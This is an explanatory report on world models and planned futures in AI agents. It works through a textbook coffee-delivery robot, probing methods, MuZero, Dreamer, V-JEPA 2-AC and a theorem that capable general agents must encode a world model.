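# Internal world models and planned futures in AI agents

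## World models, plans and memory

In artificial intelligence, a world model is anything in an agent that makes it possible to predict how the agent's actions will affect its environment. An agent is any system that observes its surroundings and acts on them: a robot, a game-playing program, a language model with access to software tools, an animal. An agent with a world model can compare courses of action before taking any of them, and may then choose one and keep to it for a while. In both cases, something inside the agent must represent events that have not happened yet. People often compare this representation to a memory, but of the future instead of the past. How closely it resembles memory depends on the mechanism. A very simple agent is enough to introduce the mechanism's parts.

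### A robot that delivers coffee

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* describes such an agent in section *6.1 Representing States, Actions, and Goals*. A robot called Rob moves between a coffee shop, Sam's office, a laboratory and a mail room, which are arranged in a ring. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. In this example it has five parts: where Rob is, whether Rob has coffee, whether Sam wants coffee, whether mail is waiting, and whether Rob is carrying mail. Four places and four yes-or-no facts give 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states. An action is something the agent can do to change the state. Rob has six: move clockwise, move counterclockwise, pick up coffee, deliver coffee, pick up mail and deliver mail.

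The transition function, p(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′, given the current state s and the action a. Each of Rob's actions has one certain result, so every probability is 0 or 1. A programmer could store the function as a table of 160 rows, one for each permitted pair of state and action, or as a dozen rules that list the preconditions and effects of each action. The planner in Shakey, one of the first robots built with AI technology, used rules of this kind. The table and the rules make the same predictions, and neither includes the possibility that Rob drops the coffee or that somebody steals it.

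Suppose Rob is in the mail room with nothing to carry, no mail is waiting, and Sam wants coffee. Given this state and a first action, the transition function predicts the next state. Applying the function again to the predicted state and a second action, and so on, produces a sequence of future states called a rollout.

| Step | Setting off clockwise | Setting off counterclockwise |
|---|---|---|
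| 1 | Rob reaches the coffee shop | Rob reaches the laboratory |
| 2 | Rob has coffee | Rob reaches Sam's office |
| 3 | Rob reaches Sam's office | Rob reaches the coffee shop |
| 4 | Sam has his coffee | Rob has coffee |
| 5 | | Rob reaches Sam's office |
| 6 | | Sam has his coffee |

The horizon is the number of steps ahead that an agent predicts, plans or earns reward for. With a horizon of four, only the clockwise rollout ends in a delivery. With a horizon of three, neither rollout does, so the predictions give no reason to prefer one direction. A horizon can also be indefinite, which means the task will end but nobody knows beforehand how many steps it will take. The same textbook's *1.5 Agent Design Space* gives delivering coffee to a particular person as a possible example.

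The robot chooses its actions using a policy, the rule that turns an agent's observations and goal into an action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes this as π(a | h, g), the probability of action a given the history h of observations and earlier actions, and the task g. A policy need not look ahead. Rob could follow a fixed rule, "in the mail room without coffee, move clockwise", and someone who saw only his first move could not tell whether he had followed that rule or compared the two rollouts. Sensible behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an agent represents the future, and researchers who want better evidence have to look inside the agent.

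### What people mean by "world model"

Rob's transition rules are a world model in one current sense of the phrase. Roboticists have long used it instead for a record of the present. Sakagami, Lay and colleagues (2023), in *Robotic world models*, reviewed four decades of systems in which a shared software component stores what the robot's sensors and programs have reported about its surroundings, and concluded that the term had become a homonym. Some research on language models follows the roboticists' usage. Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict the next move in the board game Othello, keeps an internal map of where the discs lie now. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this map as an internal model of an external state. To keep the map current, the network has to register which discs each move flips, so it handles the effects of moves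 already played. That alone does not show that it works out the effects of moves nobody has made.

Other researchers use "world model" only for models that predict the effects of actions. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes a world model as taking the current state or observation and an action, and predicting what comes next. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note a still narrower use in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from numerical rewards. In that field, a world model is often just a learned transition function combined with a reward predictor.

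In the loosest usage, world models include generators of plausible video or text. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from the company that Fei-Fei Li co-founded, calls the video generators "renderers" and points out that the buildings in a generated drone shot may look flawless from above but lose their coherence when a viewer tries to drive through the city below. The essay contrasts renderers with simulators, which output states, and with planners, which output actions and would count as policies in the vocabulary above.

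Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a world model. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024) divided the field into implicit representations of the world and predictions of its future. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, reported that there was still no consensus, and argued that understanding the present situation should come first and prediction should serve it. *WorldFoundry* (2026) also noted the lack of a shared definition and proposed one with separate parts for inferring the state, simulating forward and responding to actions. Some of this is a difference of emphasis, but it affects what counts as a world model. Zhu accepts any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Othello-GPT's board map therefore qualifies under Zhu's definition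 but not under the robot-learning survey's.

From here on, "world model" means a predictor of the effects of actions. A record of the present doesn't qualify because it predicts nothing. A video of one plausible future doesn't qualify either, and is of little use to an agent that can't find out how that future would change if it acted differently. A world model can be a table, a set of rules, or a pattern in a network's weights that no engineer designed. An interactive video generator also qualifies, to the extent that its frames depend correctly on the user's actions. Most learned world models operate on a latent state, a compressed internal description of the situation that a network has learned and that people can't read directly, unlike Rob's five facts.

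Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality, which let a creature try an action in thought before risking it. Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the idea into neural networks in 1990 with a control system that, as Zidan and colleagues describe it, paired a controller with a world model, an extra module that learned to predict the next inputs from earlier inputs and actions. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that the world is its own best model, because a robot that can look again at any moment has little need of an internal copy that may be out of date. His robots used a "subsumption architecture", layers of simple behaviour running from sensors to motors. Sakagami and colleagues cite it as the extreme case in which no component would ever query a world model, so there is no reason to have one. The most direct reply to Brooks is a later theorem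 that sufficiently capable agents encode a world model whether or not anyone built one in.

Brooks was right that internal copies of the world drift. The textbook's *2.4 Acting with Reasoning* describes dead reckoning, in which an agent ignores its senses and computes each new state from the last computed one. A wheel that slips or has slightly the wrong diameter adds a little error at every step, and the estimated position soon becomes useless. The textbook's remedy is to keep the model but correct it at each step by combining the predicted state with what the agent observes.

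### Predicted futures and planned futures

Both of Rob's rollouts are predicted futures, which are courses of events that the agent represents and either expects or considers, whether or not it seeks them. If the program selects the clockwise course and commits the robot to it, that course becomes a planned future, one that the agent is set to bring about. The four states and their order can stay the same, but they now control what the robot does. The world model is distinct from both courses and consists of the rules that generated them, which would generate quite different courses from another starting point.

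A planned future can contain much less detail than a rollout. It may specify only a goal, without a route to it. *6.1 Representing States, Actions, and Goals* separates achievement goals, which must be true at the end, from maintenance goals, which must hold in every state along the way and often concern safety. A planned future may also specify only a route. In *Computational Intelligence Chapter 12, Lecture 2*, Poole, Mackworth and Goebel simulate a robot that starts with a to-do list of four destinations: room o109, the storage room, o109 again, and room o103. The list doesn't include any prediction of what the robot will find in them. Some agents may use latent planning, in which a network plans in its internal activity without writing the plan out.

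An agent that chooses among its predictions, rather than only making them, risks model exploitation. This happens when it prefers a course of action because its world model overrates it. Suppose one route is a step shorter but crosses a wet floor where Rob would spill the coffee. Rob's rules don't include spills, so a search through rollouts will pick that route every time. More searching makes the problem worse, because a wider search has more chances to find courses of action that the model overrates.

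### Three kinds of memory

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of memory, so anyone comparing plans with memory has to specify which kind they mean. Working memory keeps information active briefly for use in a current task, such as a telephone number between reading it and dialling it. Episodic memory is memory of particular events the subject experienced, such as last Tuesday's delivery, when the lift broke down. Prospective memory is remembering to carry out an intended action at a later time or cue, such as posting a letter when passing a postbox.

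A network's ability to keep a future word active while it computes the present one can be compared to working memory. An agent that sets an intention aside for an hour and resumes it at the right cue seems to be using something closer to prospective memory, and evidence of the first ability doesn't show that a system has the second. The comparison with episodic memory is the most ambitious, because philosophers disagree about whether remembering a past event and imagining a future one are the same kind of mental act.

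Robotics distinguishes real-world time, when things happened, from belief time, when a robot held a given belief about them. For example, Sakagami and colleagues describe a robot that picks up an object from a table, drops it on the way to another place without detecting the accident, and then fails to set it down there. A stored plan and a stored memory can have the same belief time, since an agent may form both in the morning and still hold both at noon, but they differ in the time of the event they are about.

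### Probes and interventions

Researchers can read Rob's to-do list directly, but a network's latent state is a long list of unlabeled numbers. To read it, they use a probe, a small classifier trained to extract a piece of information from a network's internal activity. They run the network on many inputs, record its activity, and label each recording with the fact they want to extract, such as where the next delivery goes. They then train the probe on some of the recordings and test it on the rest.

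A good score is easy to over-read. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, a preprint by an independent researcher, argues that a score has no fixed meaning without two reference points. The floor is the best score that simple inputs alone would allow, and the ceiling is the best that the network's full input would allow. What counts is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

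Garg trained networks to combine the results of simulated scientific studies and probed them for a quantity that the calculation requires. The probe scored 0.64 on data like the training data and 0.40 on a different sort of data, where 1 is perfect prediction. The second data contained less to find, and relative to that the network did as well as before. The highest achievable score fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the baseline rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe therefore recovered 78% of the range between baseline and maximum on the first data and 82% on the second. Garg also rechecked four influential probing studies of language models, one of them on the Othello board, against a baseline computed from the input text. Some of the claims held up, but the text alone largely explained others.

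The baseline matters a good deal when testing for represented futures, because the future can often be guessed from the present. If Rob is leaving the coffee shop with a cup and Sam wants coffee, Rob's next stop is easy to guess. A probe that extracts "office" from Rob's internal activity may be detecting only that he is carrying a cup.

Even a probe that scores above the floor shows only that the information is present, and a network may contain information that it never uses. Researchers test for use with an intervention, in which they change the internal activity and check whether behaviour changes in the particular way the new content would call for. A change in behaviour alone is not persuasive, because a large enough disturbance will alter almost any network's output. One method, activation patching, copies activity from another run of the same network into the current one. Othello-GPT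 passed a test of this general kind. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) recounts that probes read the board with over 99% accuracy from the end of the fourth layer onwards, and that altering the activity along the directions the probes had found changed the network's behaviour.

### Five questions for every case

The surveys and textbooks above give no common test of whether a system represents futures that works for robots, games, language models and brains. The five questions below are this report's own way of comparing them, and someone with other interests might choose different questions.

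1. Where does the agent hold the future? It may be in a written list, in a search program's store of rollouts, or in latent activity that only a probe can reach. For an agent that merely reacts, the answer may be nowhere.

2. Does the future outlast the step that computed it? An agent can work out a whole route, take one step, throw the route away and compute it afresh. If the world stays put it will arrive at the same route each time, and its behaviour will look like steady commitment although it has stored nothing. Any comparison with prospective memory needs a future that persists.

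3. Does changing the future change behaviour? If someone replaces the storage room with another destination on the to-do list and the robot goes to the new place, the list was in control. If the robot still goes to storage, the list was a commentary on a decision made elsewhere.

4. Does the agent revise the future when the world changes? The robot that lost its object on the way carried on towards its destination because nothing had told it of the loss. Persistence and revision pull against each other, and an agent can fail by abandoning plans too easily as well as by clinging to them.

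5. What marks the future as future rather than past? A date would do it, or a place on a list headed "to do". Many systems have no such mark. Sakagami and colleagues observe that many robotic world models do not represent time at all, and among the things that robot programs commonly write into them are the expected outcomes of actions. An entry such as "the cup is on the table" may then record what a camera detected or what the arm was supposed to achieve, and the entry looks the same in both cases.

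## MuZero and Dreamer, agents that imagine futures in a learned simulator

Rob's programmer wrote the robot's transition rules by hand, but MuZero and Dreamer learn theirs from experience and use them to simulate untried courses of action. DeepMind introduced MuZero in 2019 to play board games and Atari video games. Dreamer is a series of agents that Danijar Hafner and various co-authors have developed since that year, mostly for video games and simulated robots.

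MuZero and Dreamer simulate at different times. MuZero simulates just before each move and uses the results to choose it, which is known as decision-time planning. Dreamer simulates during training to improve a policy that later acts without simulating, which is known as background planning (Brea, 2024, *Applications of Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, university lecture). This timing largely determines whether the agent represents a future when it acts.

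### How MuZero chooses a move

MuZero has three neural networks, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe in three lines:

- Representation: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ). The network turns the observations so far into a latent state. In Go it uses the last eight board positions, and in Atari the last 32 frames and actions.
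- Dynamics: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ). Given a latent state and a candidate action, the network predicts the immediate reward and the next latent state. This is the world model proper.
- Prediction: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ). For any latent state, the network estimates which actions look promising (p) and how much reward will follow in total (v).

To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree. The root is the latent state of the current position, each branch is an action, and each node below the root is the latent state that the dynamics network predicts after the action leading to it. Each simulation adds one node in three stages.

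1. Selection. Starting from the root, the program follows the action with the highest score until it reaches one it has not tried. The score is roughly Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)). Q is the average value found so far behind that action, P is the prediction network's first opinion of it, N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried it, N(s) counts all tries from that state, and c is a number near 1.25. An action therefore scores well if it has turned out well, or if it looks promising and the search has neglected it.
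2. Expansion. The dynamics network computes the reward and latent state that the untried action leads to, and the prediction network evaluates the new state.
3. Backup. The program carries that evaluation back along the path to the root, adding the predicted rewards on the way, and updates Q and N for each action it passed.

MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. It then picks an action according to how often the search tried each one from the root.

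MuZero has no built-in rules of the game. The game supplies the list of legal moves in the actual position, but inside the tree the search can consider illegal moves or continue past the end of the game, and only training discourages this. To train the networks, the program takes a recorded stretch of play, encodes the first position, and feeds the next five real actions into the dynamics network. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the reward received, the predicted value with the return that followed, and the suggested actions with those the search preferred at the time. This training does not require the latent state to resemble a board or contain enough information to reconstruct one.

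In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded its predecessor AlphaZero, which had the rules built in. Its median score across 57 Atari games was 2,041%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. However, it scored no points in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare.

MuZero's reliance on looking ahead when choosing a move varied by game. In Go, the trained player performed about as well as a search with a perfect model, even at 10 seconds a move, a hundred times the search time used in training. In Atari, extra search helped only a little, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations. MuZero still played well with a single simulation, which means following the prediction network's first suggestion. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that the trained network had absorbed the benefits of search, and that the model was less accurate in Atari. *Demystifying MuZero Planning*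 supports the point about accuracy. Its experiments used a decoder to turn predicted latent states back into observations, and the predicted sequences matched real ones better in board games than in Atari.

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* examined MuZero on Atari, Go on a small board, simulated robot control and two puzzle-like games. Planning helped most during learning, by supplying better targets and data, and plans two steps deep were often enough. Much of the benefit of MuZero's lookahead therefore comes from changing the network's weights, as in Dreamer, so the two agents are more alike than their designs suggest.

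### What becomes of the tree

After each move, MuZero receives a new observation, encodes it as the root of a new search tree, and stops using the old tree to choose actions. (In the Atari tests, it searched only on every fourth frame and repeated the chosen action in between.) It saves the share of visits that each action received at the old root, along with the root's estimated value, in a replay buffer, a store of past play that also holds the observations, actions and rewards. Training then teaches the prediction network to estimate the visit shares and value directly, without the hundreds of simulations the search needed.

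Other programs keep part of the tree for the next search. *Geometry-Aware MCTS for Extremal Problems in Combinatorial Geometry* (2026) starts the next search from the chosen branch and deletes the rest, which is safe because every action in its problems has only one possible result. Where results are uncertain, old branches may describe situations that never occurred. *Enhancements for Real-Time Monte-Carlo Tree Search in General Video Game Playing* (2024) therefore multiplies the old scores and visit counts by a factor between 0 and 1 before searching again. For MuZero, reuse would mean continuing from a predicted latent state even though one based on a real observation is available.

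A small example shows what the agent gains by starting again. Suppose Rob can set off for the coffee shop (action A) or stay and sort the mail (action B), and that a reward one step later counts for 0.9 of its face value. This factor is the discount. Rob's world model predicts rewards of 0 and then 10 for A, and of 1 and then 1 for B:

- A: 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9
- B: 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9

Rob takes A, arrives, and finds the coffee shop shut. MuZero's dynamics network predicts one result for each action, so the old tree contains only the branch in which the shop was open. MuZero therefore runs a new search from the current situation, with the shop shut. Suppose the best course it finds has predicted rewards of 1 and then 1, which is worth 1.9. Rob keeps no plan from the old search, so the earlier prediction of 10 doesn't affect what he does next.

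In training, MuZero's value target adds the rewards actually received to the discounted value that a later search found. With a one-step target, the original position gets 0 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71, far below the 9 that the first search estimated. (The real program uses ten steps in Atari and the rest of the game in board games.) Training on this target lowers the value that the networks assign to similar positions.

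A variant, MuZero Reanalyze, uses its current networks to search old positions in the replay buffer again. These new searches serve only to produce better training targets. With 200 million frames of play per game, it reached a median Atari score of 731%, against 431% for the best earlier agent in the same comparison.

### How Dreamer learns from imagined futures

Dreamer's latent state has two parts. The recurrent state, h, is a running summary of what has happened so far. The other part, z, describes the present input. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the paper on the third version, DreamerV3, compute them like this:

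- hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁): the new summary, from the old summary, the old description and the last action.
- ẑₜ, predicted from hₜ alone: what the input is likely to be.
- zₜ, computed from hₜ and the actual input xₜ: the corrected description.

When Rob sets off for the coffee shop, h records the departure, and ẑ might represent an open shop. Once the camera image arrives, z represents a closed shop, and the next h incorporates the correction. This is the same remedy used for errors in dead reckoning, with learned networks in place of wheel measurements.

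Training pulls ẑ towards z, so that predictions match observations. It also pulls z towards ẑ, a tenth as strongly, which favours descriptions that the model can predict. Descriptions that contain little information would also be easy to predict, so to prevent the network from settling on them, training requires it to use h and z to reconstruct the input image and predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

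Dreamer's policy is a separate network, the actor, and a further network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from a given latent state. Both learn from rollouts:

1. The program takes a recorded moment from the replay buffer and encodes it as a latent state.
2. The actor picks an action, and the world model predicts the next h, ẑ and reward. There is no camera image to correct ẑ, so the prediction stands in for the observation.
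3. The program repeats this up to a horizon of 16 steps.
4. It works out the return from each imagined state, and adjusts the actor to make an action more likely if its return beat the critic's estimate, and less likely if it fell short.

Sixteen steps is short for most tasks. DreamerV3 uses a discount of 0.997, so a reward 16 steps away still keeps about 95% of its value, and the agent can't afford to ignore what lies beyond the horizon. The critic fills the gap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the formula that combines the two sources:

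Vₜ = r̂ₜ + γ((1 − λ) v(zₜ₊₁) + λVₜ₊₁)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, γ the discount, v the critic's estimate, and λ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the rollout gets relative to the critic. Suppose γ is 0.9 and λ is 0.95, and the critic values the position after Rob's action A at 6 while the rollout predicts 10. Then A is worth 0.9 × (0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 10) = 8.82. If the critic estimated only 5 for the starting position, training makes A more likely there.

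Dreamer does not imagine rollouts while acting in its environment. It updates h and z from what it observes and samples an action from the actor, "without lookahead planning", as Hafner and colleagues put it. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls this external inference and calls the imagined rollouts internal inference. At the shut coffee shop, Dreamer would pass the corrected latent state to the actor, which would produce whatever action training had made likely in such states, without comparing the remaining options. The rollouts used in training leave only small changes to the weights of the actor and critic.

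This approach depends on an accurate world model. Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 agent, which also practised inside a learned simulator, found ways to exploit the simulator's errors. Because errors tend to grow over a rollout, this is presumably one reason to keep rollouts short.

### What Dreamer has achieved

DreamerV3 used the same training settings for more than 150 tasks, whereas earlier agents usually needed adjusting for each new domain. *Nature* published the work in April 2025, according to Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, but the figures below come from the preprint.

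| Benchmark | Experience allowed | DreamerV3's result |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games | 200 million frames | Ahead of MuZero, with a fraction of the computing |
| 16 games with randomised levels (ProcGen) | 50 million frames | Level with PPG, a specialised agent |
| 30 tasks in 3D mazes and similar worlds (DMLab) | 100 million frames | Ahead of agents that had a billion |
| 26 Atari games, very little data | 400,000 frames, about two hours | Behind EfficientZero, ahead of the other agents compared |
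| 20 control tasks from images | 1 million steps | Best result to date |
| Diamonds in Minecraft | 100 million steps | Every trained agent found at least one |

EfficientZero, the only agent in the table that beat Dreamer, searches a tree before acting, as MuZero does. This suggests that planning at decision time may help when experience is scarce, but Hafner and colleagues point out that EfficientZero also resets game levels early, which makes the comparison difficult.

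DreamerV3's diamond result in Minecraft attracted the most attention. To get a diamond, a player must find or make a sequence of 12 items in a newly generated world. Earlier agents that reached diamonds had relied on human recordings or a hand-designed curriculum. DreamerV3 used neither, and trained for nine days on one graphics processor. However, its 100 million steps amount to about 58 days of continuous play, and the experiment used a setting that made blocks easier to break. Finding a diamond at some point in training is also easier than finding one reliably. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) reports that DreamerV3 solved the task only occasionally, and suggests that its recurrent state may retain too little information over long periods.

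Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, gave Dreamer 4 a harder version of the task, with no practice in the game. The agent learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and controlled the game through mouse and keyboard actions. It first learned to predict the video, then learned to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally improved its policy on imagined rollouts. In 1,000 one-hour test episodes, Dreamer 4 obtained an iron pickaxe, the last major tool before diamonds, in 29% and diamonds in 0.7%. An agent built on Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google, obtained the pickaxe in 11%. No earlier agent had obtained diamonds by learning from recordings alone.

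Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap also tested the world model separately, by having a person play inside it. The person could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best rival model, Oasis. When the player placed a few blocks in Oasis, it soon filled in a large structure that the player hadn't built. Oasis was predicting what players usually do next instead of what this player's actions would lead to.

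Dreamer 4's design guards against a related mistake, letting the planned future distort the predicted one. The network receives the agent's task as input, but the part that predicts the world can't read that input. If it could, it might learn that agents with the task "get a diamond" tend to end up with diamonds, and predict success whatever the agent did. The team also trained the world model on an even sample of the recordings, because a sample rich in successes would have made its predictions optimistic.

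Dreamer 4 learned how to carry out each intermediate task in the diamond tests, but people supplied the long-range plan. A fixed sequence of prompts, kept outside the network, moved the agent from one task to the next.

Work from 2026 has taken the approach in several directions. To fly agile quadrotor drones, *DiffDreamer* combines a Dreamer world model with a differentiable simulator, a physics program that can also calculate how a small change in an action would change the outcome. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* addresses the memory problem through further learning after ordinary training has ended. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* addresses the possibility that an agent can play well even with a poor world model. These projects address such different problems that ranking them against Dreamer 4 would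 mean little.

### Predicting images or only representations

Dreamer learns its latent state partly by reconstructing the images it receives. This gives it plenty to learn from even when rewards are rare, and in DreamerV3 reconstruction contributed more to performance than predicting rewards and values did. But it also makes the network spend capacity on details that may never matter. MuZero keeps only what helps predict rewards, values and good moves, so its latent state may leave out things that a new goal would make important. *MuDreamer* (2024) is a version of Dreamer without reconstruction.

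Joint-embedding prediction also avoids generating images. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, hid parts of video clips and trained a network to predict representations of the hidden parts rather than their pixels. A second network, the encoder, produces these representations. If it gave every clip the same representation, the predictions would be perfect but useless. To prevent this, the target representations come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder that the prediction error can't alter directly. The resulting representation is meant to capture the path of a thrown ball but not the position of each blade of grass. Zidan and colleagues describe the aim as learning which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant.

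V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of internet video without action labels. At that stage it couldn't predict the results of an agent's actions, so it wasn't yet a world model in the sense used here. Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on under 62 hours of robot arm video paired with data on the arm's movements. Given a representation of the scene and a proposed movement, V-JEPA 2-AC predicts the representation of the next frame.

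A person supplies a photograph of the goal. The program samples many sequences of movements, uses the predictor to simulate each one, and measures how far the final predicted representation is from the photograph's representation. It keeps the best sequences, samples new ones near them, and repeats the process several times. The arm then carries out only the first movement of the best sequence, and the program plans again from a new camera image.

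In two laboratories absent from the training data, the arm came within 4 cm of its goal in three reaching tasks. Reaching is fairly easy, and the rival systems in the study also managed it. To pick up an object and place it elsewhere, the program needed two more photographs showing intermediate stages, and it switched from one photograph to the next after a fixed number of steps. As with Dreamer 4, people had divided the task into stages in advance.

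Like MuZero, V-JEPA 2-AC therefore plans at decision time and does not predict images. Whether a model predicts images is separate from when the agent uses the model. One practical advantage of images is that people can look at an imagined future and notice errors, such as a wall appearing from nowhere. To check a predicted representation, they first need a decoder or a probe.

### Where these agents keep the future

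Dreamer has several internal stores, and they are easy to confuse because all of them can contain latent states or the material for them.

| Store | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state | A summary of what the agent has observed and done | The agent revises it at every step |
| Replay buffer | Records of past observations, actions and rewards | Until newer records replace them |
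| Rollout | Predicted states, actions and rewards | Usually until the training update that uses it |
| Weights | What training has made of all the above | Until further training changes them |

The recurrent state retains information about the past, and the replay buffer stores past experience for training but is not available to the actor while it acts. Only the rollout represents a sequence of future events.

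MuZero stores possible futures in its search tree, and V-JEPA 2-AC stores them as a set of candidate movement sequences and their predicted results. A Dreamer agent has no such store while it is acting. Its critic can estimate future reward, but this estimate doesn't describe a course of events, and the actor doesn't need it to choose an action. An actor trained this way might develop some latent planning of its own, but finding out would require probes and interventions because the design alone doesn't settle the question.

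None of the three systems keeps a detailed imagined future for long. MuZero's search tree lasts for one decision, V-JEPA 2-AC discards everything in its plan after the first movement, and Dreamer stops generating rollouts when training ends. Steady behaviour from MuZero therefore doesn't show that it has stored a plan. The goal does persist, such as the photograph or the list of stages, and people provided it in these experiments.

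We can mostly tell from how these programs are built whether the represented future drives their behaviour. Changing the visit counts in MuZero's tree changes the move it makes, and giving V-JEPA 2-AC a different goal photograph changes where the arm goes. Judging by the Atari results, though, MuZero would often have played well without the tree. In Dreamer, altering a rollout during training can change later behaviour through the weights, but after training there are no more rollouts to alter.

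These agents all revise easily because they commit to so little. MuZero and V-JEPA 2-AC plan again from each new observation, and Dreamer corrects its latent state and reacts. But an intention can't persist on its own. If a task requires the agent to remember at noon something it decided at nine, the decision has to stay in the recurrent state, or somebody has to supply it again.

These agents mark a state as future mostly by where the program puts it. In Dreamer, a predicted ẑ and a corrected z have the same format, so the program keeps them apart by storing them in different places. In MuZero, a state's depth in the search tree shows that it is predicted. A predicted state is in the future only relative to its starting point. Dreamer starts its rollouts from recorded moments, so an imagined step may represent what would have happened last week if the agent had acted differently.

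## A proof that capable agents encode a world model

MuZero and Dreamer have world models because engineers built networks to learn them. Many other agents, called model-free, have no such component and learn a policy directly from rewards or examples. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that even these agents must learn a world model if they can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals. The proof is a procedure for extracting the model from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent.

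### What the theorem assumes

The environment must have a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that stay the same over time. Every state must also be reachable from every other. Rob's coffee world fails this last condition, because once Sam has his coffee, no action makes him want another. A version in which Sam wanted coffee again and new mail arrived from time to time would meet it. The agent must see the complete state and be deterministic, always taking the same action given the same history and goal.

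A simple goal specifies some states, or states combined with actions, and whether the agent must reach them now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and the depth n is the number of sub-goals in it. For example, "Pick up coffee at the coffee shop, then deliver it in Sam's office" has a depth of 2. Goals can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that may either repair a machine by following a prescribed sequence of actions or find an engineer and report the fault.

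The agent's failure rate, δ, compares it with the best possible agent:

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.25 must achieve it at least 60% of the time. The theorem requires this for every goal up to depth n, but makes no assumptions about how the agent works or was trained.

Under these conditions, Theorem 1 states that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

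|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose the floor outside the coffee shop is slippery. When Rob tries to move clockwise from there, he reaches Sam's office with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays where he is. A researcher who wants to extract this number from Rob's policy can give him a goal with two alternatives:

- move clockwise first, and then have at most k of ten attempts at the slippery stretch succeed; or
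- move counterclockwise first, and then have more than k of the ten succeed.

Rob has to keep returning to the coffee shop to make the attempts, but he can't affect how often his wheels slip. His only real decision is the opening move, which commits him to one alternative, and a capable agent chooses the more likely one.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better opening move |
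|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Counterclockwise |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Counterclockwise |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Clockwise |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Clockwise |

The researcher raises k one step at a time and notes where Rob's opening move changes. It changes at k = 7, so the estimate is 7/10, or 0.7. In general, the move changes at the median number of successes, which is always close to P times the number of attempts.

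A less capable agent may switch too early or too late, but only where the two alternatives have similar chances of success. With a δ of 0.5, Rob could switch at 6, 7 or 8. He couldn't switch at 5, because a 0.15 chance is less than half of 0.85.

Rob never has to make the ten attempts, because the researcher needs only his first action for each goal. Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for trying the move and one for its result, and the opening move adds one more, so ten attempts give a depth of 21. To recover the whole transition function, the researcher repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

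### How accurate the extracted model must be

The error bound depends on the probability itself, the depth of the goals and the failure rate.

| True probability P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 5,001 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 5,001 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 51 | 0 | 0.006 |

Reducing the error by a factor of ten requires goals about a hundred times deeper. For nearly perfect agents and deep goals, Richens and colleagues derive a better rate, with an error of roughly δ/√n + 1/n. In the third row, an agent that succeeds only 1% as often as the best possible agent must still encode the probability to within 0.1, provided it can maintain that record on goals with 5,001 sub-goals.

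The last row shows that an agent can be very good at goals of moderate length without having learned about rare accidents. The error is only 0.006, but that is six times the probability itself. A depth of 51 allows 25 attempts, in which an event with a probability below about 2.7% will probably never happen. A perfect agent would therefore make the same choices whether Rob spilled the coffee once in a hundred trips or once in a thousand. The goals would need at least 693 attempts, or a depth of nearly 1,400, for the once-in-a-thousand spill to affect those choices.

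### Agents with only immediate goals

At a depth of 1, the bound involves division by zero and so sets no limit on the error. This might be only a weakness of the proof, so Richens and colleagues separately examined agents whose every goal must be achieved by the next state. Their Theorem 2 shows that even if such an agent is perfect, its policy puts no limits on any transition probability.

The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every policy is perfect for immediate goals there, whatever the probabilities are, so an observer can't learn the probabilities from any policy. More generally, if Rob moves clockwise when told to be in the office at the next step, an observer can infer that clockwise is at least as likely to get him there as any other action, but the chances could be 0.9 against 0.1 or 0.02 against 0.01.

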